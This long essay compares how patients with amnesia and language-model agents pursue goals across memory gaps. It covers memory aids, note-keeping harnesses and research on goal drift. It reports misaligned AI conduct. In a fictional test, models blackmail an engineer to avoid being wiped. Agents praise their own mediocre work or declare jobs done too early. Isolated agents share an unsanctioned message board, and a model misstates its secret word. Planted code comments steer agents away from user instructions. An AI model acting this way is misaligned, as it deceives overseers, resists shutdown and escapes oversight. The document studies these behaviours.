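R.P. had almost the opposite problem to the patients with amnesia. She remembered her goals and wanted to achieve them, but often couldn't get started, whereas Angie could carry out a project competently once she had read what it was. Memory is therefore not enough for pursuing a goal, and an alarm can help both people who forget an intention and people who remember it but fail to act on it. A patient with both problems is harder to help. Baldwin and Powell describe an ABAB study in which text messages helped two people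 with mild to moderate memory problems, but not three with more severe memory problems and poor executive function.

A patient's daily habit can also serve as a reminder. *Compensatory Strategies to Improve Functional Cognition Post-Stroke* recommends plans such as "when I brush my teeth in the morning, then I will take my medications." A person with severe amnesia would probably need to practice the sequence until it became automatic, because she could forget the plan before the next morning.

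### An aid that nobody else would notice

Baldwin and Powell's patient, JA, was a 43-year-old man with a severe head injury from an assault. His verbal memory, visual memory and executive function were all severely impaired. He knew he had a problem but refused to use a diary, a wall calendar or sticky notes, because he believed people would think "less of him" if they saw him using one.

The researchers worked out with JA and his wife what sort of aid he would accept. It had to be small and discreet, alert him to what he needed to do, involve no handwriting and cost nothing extra. Google Calendar met all these conditions, because its reminders arrived as ordinary text messages on the phone he already had. He received several messages for each event, the first at ten the night before and the last five minutes before it started.

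For six weeks without reminders and six with them, his wife recorded how often he forgot medical appointments, the rehabilitation service and the mosque. She also recorded three problems for which he got no reminders, namely losing his keys, forgetting social events and forgetting to pass on messages. (The researchers texted her every evening to remind her to do this.)

Baldwin and Powell compared each of the six weeks with reminders to each of the six without, which makes 36 pairs. JA forgot a smaller share of his appointments in the week with reminders in 32.5 of the pairs (counting ties as half), or 90%. They call this a 90% improvement, meaning that he did better consistently, not that he forgot 90% less. If the reminders had no effect, the figure would be around 50%.

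The researchers had decided against withdrawing the reminders, but there was an accidental test when JA mislaid his phone in one week of the reminder period. He forgot a third of his appointments that week, and after he found the phone he forgot none for the rest of the study. His memory for social events and messages did not improve over the twelve weeks. He did lose his keys less often, because he had started keeping his phone in a fixed place and decided to do the same with his keys. Two months after the study he came to a review meeting without anyone prompting him, and said he was still using the calendar.

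JA's case suggests that an aid must fit how a person sees himself. Baldwin had earlier found that fit with a person's lifestyle predicted the use of memory aids better than the injury itself did. *Making technology work after acquired brain injury* (Ownsworth, Williams and colleagues, 2025) also advises clinicians to choose the combination of technologies that best suits a person's preferences and lifestyle. But embarrassment doesn't always stop people from using an aid. Kime's patient disliked carrying her datebook in public and at first resisted the watch, yet with constant encouragement she came to rely on both.

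People also give up aids for more practical reasons. R.P. had used a pager successfully for about five years before she took part in the later study. Hoping to become more independent, she then switched to an electronic organizer that she programmed herself, but she gradually stopped using it. Her husband thought the pager had worked better because its messages seemed to come from someone else.

### How often aids work

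These cases show that an aid can work for some people, but reviewers disagree about how much aids help in general. *Preserving Prospective Memory in Daily Life* (Jones and Benge, 2021) covered 73 studies and recommended electronic aids as the most comprehensive and cost-effective support for adults with brain injuries. *A systematic review of personal smart technologies* (Kettlewell, das Nair and Radford, 2019) pooled results from trials of phones and similar devices and found no significant effect on whether people achieved their goals. It judged the evidence insufficient and called for more randomized trials.

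Small trials can easily miss a real effect, and there are few to pool. Soda, Bartucca and colleagues, in *A Systematic review and meta-analysis on prospective memory rehabilitation in adults*, found 27 studies of any treatment for prospective memory published from 2008 to 2024, 14 of them randomized trials. Getting people to take part is also hard. *AppReminders* (2023), which compared ApplTree with Google Calendar, randomized 29 people, but only 21 came to a session to learn to use their app.

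A 2026 pilot trial, *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program*, gave voice assistants to older people with early dementia or mild cognitive impairment. After 12 weeks, these people reported using more memory strategies than the control group did, but it is still uncertain whether they remembered more. Most participants in all these trials had much better memories than Angie or Kime's patient, so the average results are a poor guide to how people with severe amnesia would do.

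Technology also rarely replaces the people who help. *Service user experiences of using assistive technology* (2026) reports that caregivers often continue to give backup reminders and fix problems with the devices. JA forgot several tasks one week when vandals damaged the local phone mast. Someone in his position needs a backup, which for most people is a relative.

### Who sets the goals

A reminder can get someone to do something that isn't her goal. If staff in a care home set an alarm labeled "take your pills" and a resident takes them, she may want to stay healthy, or she may just be following the instruction. The success rate is the same in both cases, so it matters who chose the tasks.

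| Study | Who chose the tasks | Who set up the reminders |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroPage trial | The participants | Staff |
| JA | JA, with his wife and a researcher | A researcher |
| R.P. | R.P. and her husband | R.P. and her husband wrote the schedule, and the service sent it |
| Kime's patient | Staff at first, later the patient as well | Staff and family at first, later the patient |

JA had learned to enter events himself, but during the six weeks of reminders the researcher entered them all, after asking him and his wife about upcoming events. Going to the mosque was still his own aim, and he decided how far in advance the messages should come. The researcher's help didn't make JA's goals any less his own, just as an executive still has her own goals when a secretary keeps her diary.

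R.P. is a harder case because she might seem to be simply following instructions. Fish and colleagues suggest that her pager, whose messages seemed to her to come from someone else, may have worked partly by appealing to her urge to help people. But she was still pursuing her own goal, because she had helped to write the messages and wanted the result. In the same way, a woman who asks a friend to drag her out of bed for a run is pursuing her own goal, even if she is only doing as she is told when she gets up.

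It is less clear whose goals are involved when patients live in an institution. In *Effects of Introducing the Bbrainklok as a Digital External Memory Aid*, Smits, Oudman and colleagues (2026) gave a digital reminder clock to people with Korsakoff's syndrome in long-term care. Staff found it reliable and helpful for structuring residents' days, and residents generally liked the reminders. But if staff largely decide the day's activities, residents could follow the clock perfectly without pursuing any goals of their own.

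A little evidence suggests that whether reminders work depends on what the person wants. Baldwin and Powell mention that one participant in the 2011 trial of Google Calendar did not complete the tasks because they meant nothing to them. Researchers could test this properly by adding a few reminders for things a patient doesn't want to do, such as sorting a drawer of buttons. If she did those as reliably as the tasks she had chosen, the success rates would measure obedience, but if she ignored them, the reminders would be helping her with goals she already had.

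JA's refusal to use a diary is also evidence about goals. He consistently turned down help he needed because he wanted other people to respect him. No researcher or relative had set him that goal, and he didn't need a reminder to act on it. But the goal may well have dated from before his injury, so he could have kept it without forming any new memories.

Kime's patient provides the best example of a new goal. She sent her occupational therapist, whom she had met only after her injury, a birthday card in each of the two years after she left the program. She copied the date from one year's records to the next by herself. Sending a card is a small project, but she had to wait a year between cards.

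## Language-model agents that work from notes

A language-model agent carries a project between sessions by writing notes in a file that it reads in the next session, just as Kime's patient relied on her records for a birthday. Researchers can also test these agents in ways that nobody would test Angie. They can clear an agent's context whenever they like, remove or forge its notes, and repeat the run hundreds of times.

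### One feature across two sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes how the company's engineers got its model Claude to work on a web app too big for one session. (A harness is also called a scaffold.) Their example was a request for a clone of claude.ai, the company's chat site. In the first session, Claude expands this request into a list of more than 200 features, marks them all as failing, and creates a progress file, a start-up script and a first saved version of the project.

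Every later session repeats the same cycle. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a documentation page for developers, now recommends a similar one for software projects that take several sessions:

1. The scaffold starts a session with a fresh context and puts in a standing instruction to make progress on the project.
2. The model reads the progress file, the history of changes to the code and the list of features.
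3. It picks one failing feature and writes the code for it.
4. It tries the feature out as a user would, and marks it as passing only if it works.
5. It saves the code, writes down what it has finished and what remains, and stops.

One item on the list was a button that opens a new chat. Suppose the model writes the button's code on Monday but has no room left in its context to test it. It saves the code and adds a line to the progress file: "New chat button built, not yet tested." On Tuesday a new session starts, and the model has no record of the button except these files. It reads the line, finds the feature still marked as failing, opens the app and clicks the button. The last of the five test steps on the list is to check that the new conversation appears in the sidebar. The conversation isn't there, so the model fixes the code, repeats the test and marks the feature as passing.

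Without such a list, Claude tended to fail in two ways. Sometimes it tried to build the whole app at once and ran out of context with a feature half built and nothing written down, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. At other times, it started a new session, saw that much of a partly built app worked, and declared the job done.

A language-model agent can declare an app finished too early, because an app with 80 of its 200 planned features looks much like a finished app with 80 features. A person with amnesia who is washing dishes would not make this mistake, since she can see that a wet plate needs drying. The code shows what earlier sessions did but not everything the user wanted, so the agent also needs a record of what the user asked for.

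In this arrangement the overall goal comes from the user's request. By the fiftieth session, though, the agent gets its task, such as making the button work, from a list that a model wrote. The model treats a list of failing features as work to do because of its training.

The notes can also contain aims that the user never mentioned. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a newer scaffold, in which a planning agent expands a short request into a full specification. The engineer asked for a program for making retro video games, with a level editor, a sprite editor, character behaviors and a test mode. The planner's specification had 16 features, including sound effects and shareable links. An agent that built the shareable links would be pursuing an aim that it got from a file and that no person had chosen, although the engineer had told the planner to be ambitious.

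Clearing the context can even help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, and restarting it from a handoff file solved the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer stopped clearing the context and ran the agents in one continuous session, with software summarizing the older parts of the conversation as it grew. The agents still depended on a shortened record of their past, but they no longer had to write all of it themselves.

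When a developer turns on Anthropic's memory tool, the software adds a warning to the model's instructions: "Your context window might be reset at any moment." The warning is in the agent's context from the start, so the agent doesn't have to discover its limitation. Lonni Sue Johnson, by contrast, relied on her schedule without ever admitting to a memory problem.

### An agent that played Pokémon

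A Claude agent has also played the video game Pokémon using notes. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's advice to developers, the agent kept precise tallies over thousands of steps. Its notes covered its objectives, the regions it had explored and its combat strategies, and it kept using the notes after its context was reset.

This run shows that an agent can continue a long game from notes, but not how much the notes helped. A saved game itself preserves a lot, such as the player's location and the team's strength. Measuring the notes' effect would require running the same agent from the same saved game without them.

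It is also unclear how much of the goal came from the notes. The agent's training data surely included many accounts of people playing Pokémon, so even without notes it might have headed for the next opponent because players in those accounts do. Researchers could test this with an invented game that has an unusual aim, such as losing every battle by exactly one point. If the agent pursued that aim after a reset only when its notes contained it, the goal would have come from the notes.

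### Taking notes away

Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, tested what a note has to contain. In their simulation, an agent moves 10, 50 or 200 database tables to a new system, one at a time. Partway through, it discovers a setting it must keep using. It then starts a job that takes hours, and its session ends. When it resumes, it must give the job's identification number, the number of tables it has moved, the next table and the setting. A run succeeds only if all four answers are right. The same small commercial model was the agent in every run.

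| What the agent could read when it resumed | Successes out of 20, 10 tables | 50 tables | 200 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its full history | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| A note written from a list of the four facts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A note with contents of its own choosing | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| "Waiting for the migration job to finish" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 200 tables, the agent did as well with the note based on the list as with the full history, while reading about 640 tokens instead of 8,308. But when the agent chose what to write, it usually left something out, and it did so more often as the history got longer.

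The single success in 20 understates how much these agents got right. In 17 of the 19 failures, the agent correctly gave its job, the next table and the setting, and lacked only the number of tables it had moved. It could probably have continued the work, though it could not have reported how far it had got. Similarly, Angie could do her job but could not say what it involved.

The researchers also supplied the questions, so the agent never had to work out that there was a migration to finish. The experiment therefore tested only whether a note preserves facts. To test whether it also preserves a goal, the researchers could have restarted the agent with its note and the instruction "carry on", then counted how many more tables it moved. An agent with an empty note should move none, unless it found the half-finished migration on its own.

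Other researchers have run ablations, in which they remove or change one part of an agent's memory at a time. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Astra kept images and text in files. All four ablations lowered performance on two long tasks, Diamond and Dragon. GPT-5.6-Sol did worst without its stored images, scoring 8.0 on Diamond and 8.3 on Dragon. It scored 8.7 on both when the researchers replaced its index with a plain chronological log. The agents could still get a good deal done with part of their memory missing, but none of these tests removed all of it.

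Keeping more notes can make an agent less successful. *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026) compared an agent that condenses its record of a task with a version that keeps every action and result. The version with the full record succeeded less often, by 7.3 percentage points on web shopping and 6.7 on travel planning, and used 2.4 and 1.8 times as many tokens, respectively.

When an agent sees its notes affects its performance too. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a separate memory agent kept notes for the agent doing the work. The working agent did better when it was shown all the notes at every step than when it was shown none. It scored a further 2.8 points higher, on average across types of task, when the memory agent selected the notes that mattered at that moment. People with brain injuries likewise remembered more with Google Calendar's timed alerts than with a paper diary.

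In these ablations, the experimenters set the task, and the notes helped the agent carry it out. The ablations are good evidence that notes affect how well an agent pursues a goal, but they provide little evidence about where the agent gets its goals.

### Instruction, history or training

Researchers can learn where an agent's goal comes from by putting the possible sources in conflict. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a simulated stock portfolio to manage. They used the system prompt, the instruction at the start of the context, to tell each agent either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. They then gave it news stories and emails that pushed it towards the other goal without directly ordering it to change.

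They measured how far an agent moved away from its assigned goal, which they call goal drift. Let φ be the share of its available money that the agent puts into stocks that fit the goal. The drift score is

φ(without pressure) − φ(under pressure),

or zero if this is negative. An agent that invests 80% of its money in suitable stocks when left alone, but only 60% under pressure, scores 0.2.

The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a plain instruction to maximize profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when given a plain instruction to minimize emissions. The models may have had a trained preference for low emissions, which would make them quicker to abandon profit, or the emails in favor of low emissions may have been more persuasive. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift in every case, so the wording of the goal also mattered.

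Those were models from 2024, and later ones resist this pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found practically no drift over 30 simulated quarters in any model they tested except the old GPT-4o-mini. They then ran two experiments that come closer to separating the sources of a goal:

| What they changed | What they kept | What happened |
|---|---|---|
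| The instruction, from profit to low emissions | The model and its history of trades | The GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. |
| The model, which took over from a drifting GPT-4o-mini | The instruction and the history of trades | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. |

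In both experiments, the history influenced Qwen3-235B more than the instruction did, while GPT-5.1 followed the instruction. Since all the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini read the same history, the differences between them must come mostly from their training. So an agent's goal may depend on its instruction, its history and its weights, and the balance varies from model to model.

Some agents identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. After the goal changed, they invested new money correctly but failed to sell the stocks they had bought for the old one. R.P., the woman with frontal lobe damage, could also state her aims but failed to carry them out. A better record of the goal would not have helped in either case.

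*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) provides stronger evidence that goals can come from training. The researchers gave coding agents instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The agents readily dropped these instructions but kept ones that agreed with the values. Comments planted in the code could cause them to drop an instruction. Anyone who can edit an agent's files may therefore be able to turn it away from the user's instruction by appealing to a value it already has.

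All these agents could read the whole record of what they had done, whereas an agent that starts a new session has only its notes. A fuller test would vary the instruction, the notes and the weights separately:

- The instruction could call for profit, for low emissions, or only for the agent to continue its work.
- The notes could give profit as the aim, give low emissions as the aim, or leave the aim out.
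- The model could be an ordinary one, or a version that the researchers had trained to favor low emissions.

This makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. If the agent bought stocks that fit the aim in its notes when the instruction was only to continue, its goal would have come from the notes. If only the specially trained version bought low-emission stocks when neither the instruction nor the notes contained an aim, that goal would have come from the weights. The combinations in which the sources conflict would show which one the agent follows.

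### Wrong and outdated notes

Clive Wearing got nothing from his diary because he didn't believe it, but agents more often trust their notes too much. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) gives the example of a note recording which file contains a piece of code. After a programmer reorganizes the project, the note is wrong. An agent can avoid the mistake by searching the current code before it relies on the note, but checking everything takes time.

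In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested how agents choose which notes to check. An agent inherited six one-line notes about a business and could look up the original records behind two of them. According to one note, a targeted discount had driven customers away and must not be used again. A newer record had withdrawn this warning. The agent then learned that a competitor had cut its prices a second time, which made the discount tempting.

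The agents, which ran on six models from the Claude and GPT families, followed the outdated warning in 116 of 150 runs. They looked up the record behind it about one time in five, less often than the one time in three expected from an agent that chose two notes at random. When they did look, they used the new information every time.

Nakayashiki then kept the number of lookups at two but used one of them to fetch the record behind the warning. The agents made the decision that fitted the current record in 145 of 150 runs, up from 34, so their errors had come mostly from which records they looked up. This fix required knowing in advance which note was wrong. A more practical fix was to add one sentence advising agents to check notes that limit what they might do. In a follow-up experiment, it raised the share of up-to-date decisions by 89 percentage points.

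The agents' goal in this experiment, to keep the business growing, came from the situation they were given. The bad note only ruled out one way of achieving it. Similarly, a patient whose diary warns her against a plumber who has since improved still wants her sink fixed, but she calls someone else.

Agents can also follow an outdated note because it looks current. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models a current calendar entry that put a meeting in Room B and a stored note that put it in Room A. The three larger models almost never followed a plain outdated note. But when the researchers made the note look as current as they could, partly by giving it a later date than the calendar entry, the largest model followed it every time and the smallest 63% of the time.

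The larger models were better at reading dates, which may be why a false date misled them more. Trusting the later of two entries is usually sensible, so this is partly a fault in the notes. In another set of tests, the models had only an outdated note, and they followed it 92% to 100% of the time. That is less troubling, since they had no better information. These models are tiny by current standards, so the exact figures may not hold for the best ones.

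Correcting one note may leave others wrong. If a user moves from Boston to Denver, an agent may update her address but keep a note recommending a dentist in Boston. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, reports a test of whether memory systems carry changes and deletions through to the notes that depend on them. The systems scored 3% in one category and 1% in another.

Some notes are already wrong when they are written. Anthropic's engineer found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is mediocre, so an agent that keeps its own progress file may record a success it hasn't had. The new scaffold therefore used a separate agent to test the app. Software can also record false successes. Hunt and colleagues examined 16 jobs that an agent in their company's system had handed to others through a shared task board. Three had failed, but the board software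 marked them as done because it marked a job as done whenever its worker stopped.

One of those failures also shows how an agent can recover. A worker assigned to typeset a paper hit an error and stopped without writing its report. The agent that had asked for the work fixed two defects in the paper and posted a new job, which included what the failed worker had learned about where to get the necessary software. The new worker had no memory of the earlier attempt, but it could start from that information.

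The most serious errors change the goal. *Memento*, a short guide for programmers named after the film, describes a user asking Claude Sonnet 3.7 for a plan to test an existing project. The model mistook testing for the purpose of the whole project and rewrote the README, the file that introduces a project to newcomers, to cover only testing. If nobody had noticed, the model could have read the new README in its next session and pursued a goal the user never had.

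According to a page from the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026), Anthropic's engineers stored the list of features in JSON, a rigid data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite a list stored that way.

### Memory in products at the end of 2026

Without a memory tool, a call to a language model still passes no information to the next call. A developer who wants Claude to keep notes has to turn on the memory tool and provide somewhere to store them. Many uses don't need notes. For example, a program that asks a model to sort emails one at a time can start afresh with each email.

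Products for the public increasingly come with memory. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, starts each session with a fresh context, then loads instructions written by the user and notes Claude has written from the user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic cautions that the model may pick arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. It also describes the instructions as context rather than enforced settings, so loading a goal into every session doesn't guarantee that the model will pursue it.

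Hunt and colleagues describe three personal agents that appeared within seven weeks in August and September 2026: SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Each has a computer in the cloud, where it can keep working after the user closes her laptop. Dots can also start sessions without a person. Calling such an agent memoryless would be misleading, even if the model inside it is stateless.

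But agents without memory are still common inside these larger systems. For example, the workers on Hunt and colleagues' task board started with only a written brief.

Agents may also keep records in places their developers did not intend. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by the evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had shared an unsanctioned message board.

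Some products now revise an agent's notes between sessions. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced a feature called dreaming, which reviews past sessions and stored memories on a schedule, looks for patterns and reorganizes the memories. Dreaming resembles the nightly consolidation that Karpathy said language models lack, but it changes the stored memories rather than the model's weights.

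No widely used product seems to change its model's weights while people are using it. Hope, the architecture in which parts of the network update at different rates, is a research system. But companies do replace their models with newly trained ones. When a user's agent moves to a new model, it may keep all its notes, but the new model could act on them differently, as the models that replaced GPT-4o-mini did with its history of trades.

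## Where the comparison between patients and models fails

When an agent moves to a new model, it keeps its notes, but a different model now reads them. This has never happened to a patient with amnesia. Patients and models also differ in many other ways, and not all of these differences count against the models.

### Where the aims come from

Angie presumably wanted a family before her crash, and H.M. had likes and principles before his operation. Most patients also still get hungry, cold and lonely, so some of their wants return every day without a reminder. A language model has no body and no life before its training, so any aims it has must come from that training or from the instructions in its context.

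This makes it less likely that a model has goals at all. Angie clearly had goals before her crash, so the only questions are whether goals survive without memory and whether she could add new ones. People can also doubt that a model ever had a goal to preserve, as Drexler does.

Training can give a model lasting values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how a model should behave, and only afterward on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents. What a model learns from the documents is stored in its weights, so it is present at the start of every session.

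A model can also take an instruction further than its writer intended. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional test in which a model is told to serve American interests. It learns from emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models that chose to blackmail him often reasoned that they could not serve American interests once they were gone. Almost any unfinished task gives a model a reason to avoid being switched off, so this reasoning doesn't require a survival instinct. After further training, a model with the same instruction considered five options, including blackmail, and concluded that it should allow the wipe.

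So the instruction supplied the goal, and training determined how far the model would go for it.

The difference between where patients' goals and a model's goals come from therefore matters when asking whether the model has goals, but it has very little to do with whether the model can keep them. A woman who started gardening because her doctor told her to can stick to it as stubbornly as one who has loved it since childhood.

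### Habits that go on growing

Patients keep learning after the injury, even if they can't recall doing so, but a model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Observation to Intervention* that a lasting change inside the model requires more training or a direct edit.

Some patients with amnesia can still learn slowly, while a model's weights stay fixed. This difference probably weakens the comparison more than any other. Kime's patient took 64 days to become reliable at checking her datebook, and if her brain had been as fixed as a model's weights, she would not have improved. Angie learned her driving routes slowly too. Their cases show that people can pursue goals without forming normal memories of facts and events, but not that anyone can do so without learning anything. William, who may have lost habit learning as well, would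 be a better test, but nobody has described him finishing a long project.

A model doesn't need to spend 64 days learning to check its notes, because it learned to read and follow instructions in training and the scaffold opens the notebook for it. It has fixed rules, which are enough for a task like washing plates. But it will be worse than a patient at picking up things nobody thinks to write down, such as which colleague gets irritable before lunch.

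Fixed weights even have an advantage. Patients can learn a mistake by repeating it, but repeating a mistake across sessions doesn't make a model more likely to make it again, provided it doesn't read about the earlier mistakes.

Salehjahromi and colleagues also point out that language models "lack lived episodic memory", but this doesn't distinguish models from K.C., who had none either.

Models are much easier to experiment on than brains. Researchers can change a model's weights, context or files separately and then run the same test again. To find out how much slow learning contributes, they could have one group of agents work on long projects with frozen weights and give another group a little extra training on its own work every night. If both groups finished the same number of projects, that would suggest that agents can manage without learning new habits. Researchers can't make this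 comparison with Angie because they can't stop her from forming new habits for a month.

A researcher can easily erase "finish the accounts by Friday" from an agent's file, but couldn't remove a goal from its weights as cleanly. According to Salehjahromi and colleagues, nobody can yet delete one memory from a brain or a model without changing related knowledge.

### Running only when called

A patient with amnesia is usually aware of her surroundings. If she wants to dry her laundry outside and sees the sun come out, she can act at once. A model computes nothing between calls, so it can't detect anything that happens then.

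A model that nobody calls again will never do anything more about its goal. For other models, success depends partly on how often they run. Suppose an agent is trying to get a ticket to a sold-out concert, and a program starts a session every ten minutes to check for returns. If a ticket comes up at a random moment and stays available for five minutes, the agent will see it half the time. If the agent checked every minute, it would see the ticket every time.

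An agent like this can still have a goal even if it only responds to a timer. A man who sets an alarm for four in the morning to catch a flight also relies on a timer, and we wouldn't say he gave up the trip while he was asleep.

The gaps are also less harmful to a model than to a patient. During a ten-minute gap, a patient has phone calls, visitors and passing thoughts, and these distractions make her forget. Nothing happens to a model during a gap, so if the program saves the conversation and sends it back a month later, the model can continue from the middle of a sentence.

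Unless the date is in its context, a model cannot distinguish a pause of a minute from a pause of a year, so it may try to buy a ticket for a concert that is already over. A patient can at least tell that time has passed from the weather, the length of her hair and the pile of mail. Developers can fix this by putting the date at the top of each session.

This difference therefore makes it much harder for a model to pursue a goal only when the model lacks access to a timer and the date.

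### One body and many copies

Angie was one person, but a company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Perrier and Bennett point out that this makes it hard to tell one agent from another, or to tell an agent from the model itself.

Suppose two copies of a model are planning a trip and need to book a flight and a hotel. If they can't communicate and each picks a job at random, they book both only half the time. Otherwise the traveler ends up with two flights and no hotel, or two hotels and no flight. With ten copies and ten jobs, the chance that every job gets done falls to 10!/10¹⁰, or about one in 2,800. Thinking harder doesn't help, since copies with the same weights and the same context have no reason to choose differently.

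A patient without notes may book a hotel on Monday, forget, and book it again on Tuesday. Copies of a model that can't communicate can duplicate work in the same way, as can sessions with no shared memory. A shared list prevents this in both cases. If every copy crosses off jobs on the list, ten copies can do ten jobs without duplicating any.

It therefore doesn't seem harder for many copies to bring about an outcome than for one patient, as long as the copies share records. They also have one advantage. If a copy crashes, another with exactly the same training can take over, whereas Angie's employees had to manage without her when she was ill.

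It remains unclear whether the copies of an AI system working on a project are one agent with a goal or many. Having a body helps settle this for humans, but Perrier and Bennett allow that a corporation can be one agent without a body, because stable institutions such as the law hold it together. A corporation can pursue a merger for five years while its staff change. A project with one owner, one set of files and one list of jobs might also be stable enough to count as one agent. In that case, the project team has the goal, and no copy needs to have it for longer than its own session.

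### A secret word between turns

In Hangman, one player thinks of a word, draws a blank for each letter, and tells the other player whether each guessed letter is in the word. A chat model that hosts the game has nowhere to keep the word. It can't write the word in the conversation, because the other player would see it. Some models write private reasoning before they answer and could put the word there, but standard chat programs discard that reasoning after each turn.

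Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove a theorem about this. Let *H* be the conversation so far and *x* the player's next message. A model without private state draws its reply *y* from a distribution π(*y* | *H*, *x*), so the reply depends only on text that both sides can see. The rules of the game require a particular reply, *R*(*s*, *H*, *x*), which also depends on the secret word *s*. The host has to do two things:

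- **Keep the secret.** Until the rules of the game give the word away, at least one other word must still fit everything in the conversation.
- **Stay consistent.** Every reply must be correct for one and the same word.

The theorem is that no model without private state can guarantee both. Suppose the board shows three blanks and nobody has guessed a letter. The word could be "cat" or "dog". The player asks whether there is an A. If the word is "cat", the model must fill in the middle blank, and if it is "dog", the model must say no. But the conversation is identical in both cases, so the model draws its reply from the same distribution, which can't give "yes" every time and "no" every time. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the choice can't depend on a word the model hasn't stored.

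The proof assumes that the word could have been either one, and it shows only that no single way of replying is right for every possible secret. A model whose training made it pick "cat" in every game could play without any private state. It would work out again on each turn that the word must be "cat", and the player would not notice until the second game. A model could also use a fixed rule to derive the word from the player's first message, which stays in the conversation.

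This exception matters more for goals than the theorem itself. A model needs a record of its word if it chose the word at random, but not if its weights always lead to the same word. Similarly, a person needs a record of an aim adopted on a whim, but not of one that comes from their character.

Baldelli and colleagues also tested four open-weight models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from the Qwen3 family. A simple program played four turns against each model, and the researchers then split the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether its word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the board, and one was the word the model had revealed. The model passed if it said yes to that word and no to the other four, which should have been easy if it had settled on a word.

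They did this 50 times for each model and each kind of memory, and repeated everything with a second game in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the four models.

| What the model could use besides the conversation | Hangman | Secret illness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| One of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
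| All its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A private note that it could update when it chose | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| A private note that software made it update every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The figures for private notes come from the simplest version, in which the model rewrites the whole note each time. The existing memory systems hardly helped with Hangman because they stored the wrong information. One recorded that the player wanted to guess the letter H, but it could not record the model's own word, which had never appeared in the conversation. The low figures in the bottom rows for the secret illness come from one model, the smaller Qwen3, which had a strong tendency to reveal the illness.

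The models were small or medium-sized and played parlor games, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the best agents at the end of 2026. But the theorem also applies to larger models, which could only get better at deriving the same word from the same conversation.

A patient with amnesia would do better than the chat model at first. She can think of "planet", repeat it silently to herself and check each letter against it. If the phone rings, she will probably lose the word and her advantage over the model, although she could have written the word on a card beforehand and put it face down on the table.

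Comparing a model's context to a patient's working memory fails in one respect, because a patient's working memory is private, while a chatbot's context is a transcript that the other participant can read. A model does have some privacy within a single reply. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. But on the next turn, all that remains of this unwritten reasoning is the reply and whatever the model can work out again from the text.

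This makes a plain chat model less likely to have goals that depend on a choice it has to hide. It can't be relied on to plan a surprise party while talking to the guest of honor, or to keep to a lowest price that it made up before a negotiation. This limitation doesn't affect the many goals that can be stated openly, such as fixing a bug. Even in Hangman, the model kept its aim of hosting the game because the player's request was in the conversation, and only the word was missing. Since a private note of a few lines solved most of the problem, the result is more about how companies build chat programs than about what models can do.

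### Knowing about the loss

Many patients, like Lonni Sue Johnson, don't recognize their memory problem. This makes them harder to help, because someone who doesn't know that she forgets has no reason to write things down. But developers can tell a model about its limits, which should make it more likely to keep the notes it needs for a long project.

A model may not act on what it could easily work out. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to host a game of Hangman, and then asked whether the word contained an A. None admitted that it had no word. Gemini 3's reasoning summaries showed that it first chose GALAXY, but on the next turn decided that the word was JUNGLE and told the player that there was no A.

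When the researchers asked whether the word was written down anywhere, all three models answered that it wasn't. ChatGPT described its claim to have thought of a word as only role-play. I don't think these answers show much insight, because the question asked the models to be completely honest and to "please admit" it if they couldn't see the word.

Being able to tell a model about its condition is only a small advantage, because a routine seems to help more. The smaller Qwen3 model passed the Hangman test 12% of the time when it could decide whether to update its private note, and 92% of the time when software made it update the note on every turn, though it had instructions about the note in both cases. Routine also worked for Johnson, despite her lack of insight.

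### Reading more notes, faster

A person who reads 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours to read 100,000 words. A patient with severe amnesia would forget the first page long before reaching the last. Current models can take in a text of that length all at once at the start of every session.

A model can work with much more text at once than a patient with anterograde amnesia can, which makes it more likely to succeed at a long project. Angie had to organize her folders and annotations so that she could understand them at a glance, while an agent can read the whole history of a piece of software before changing any code. It can also compare page 3 of a document with page 300, which Angie could do only with both pages in front of her.

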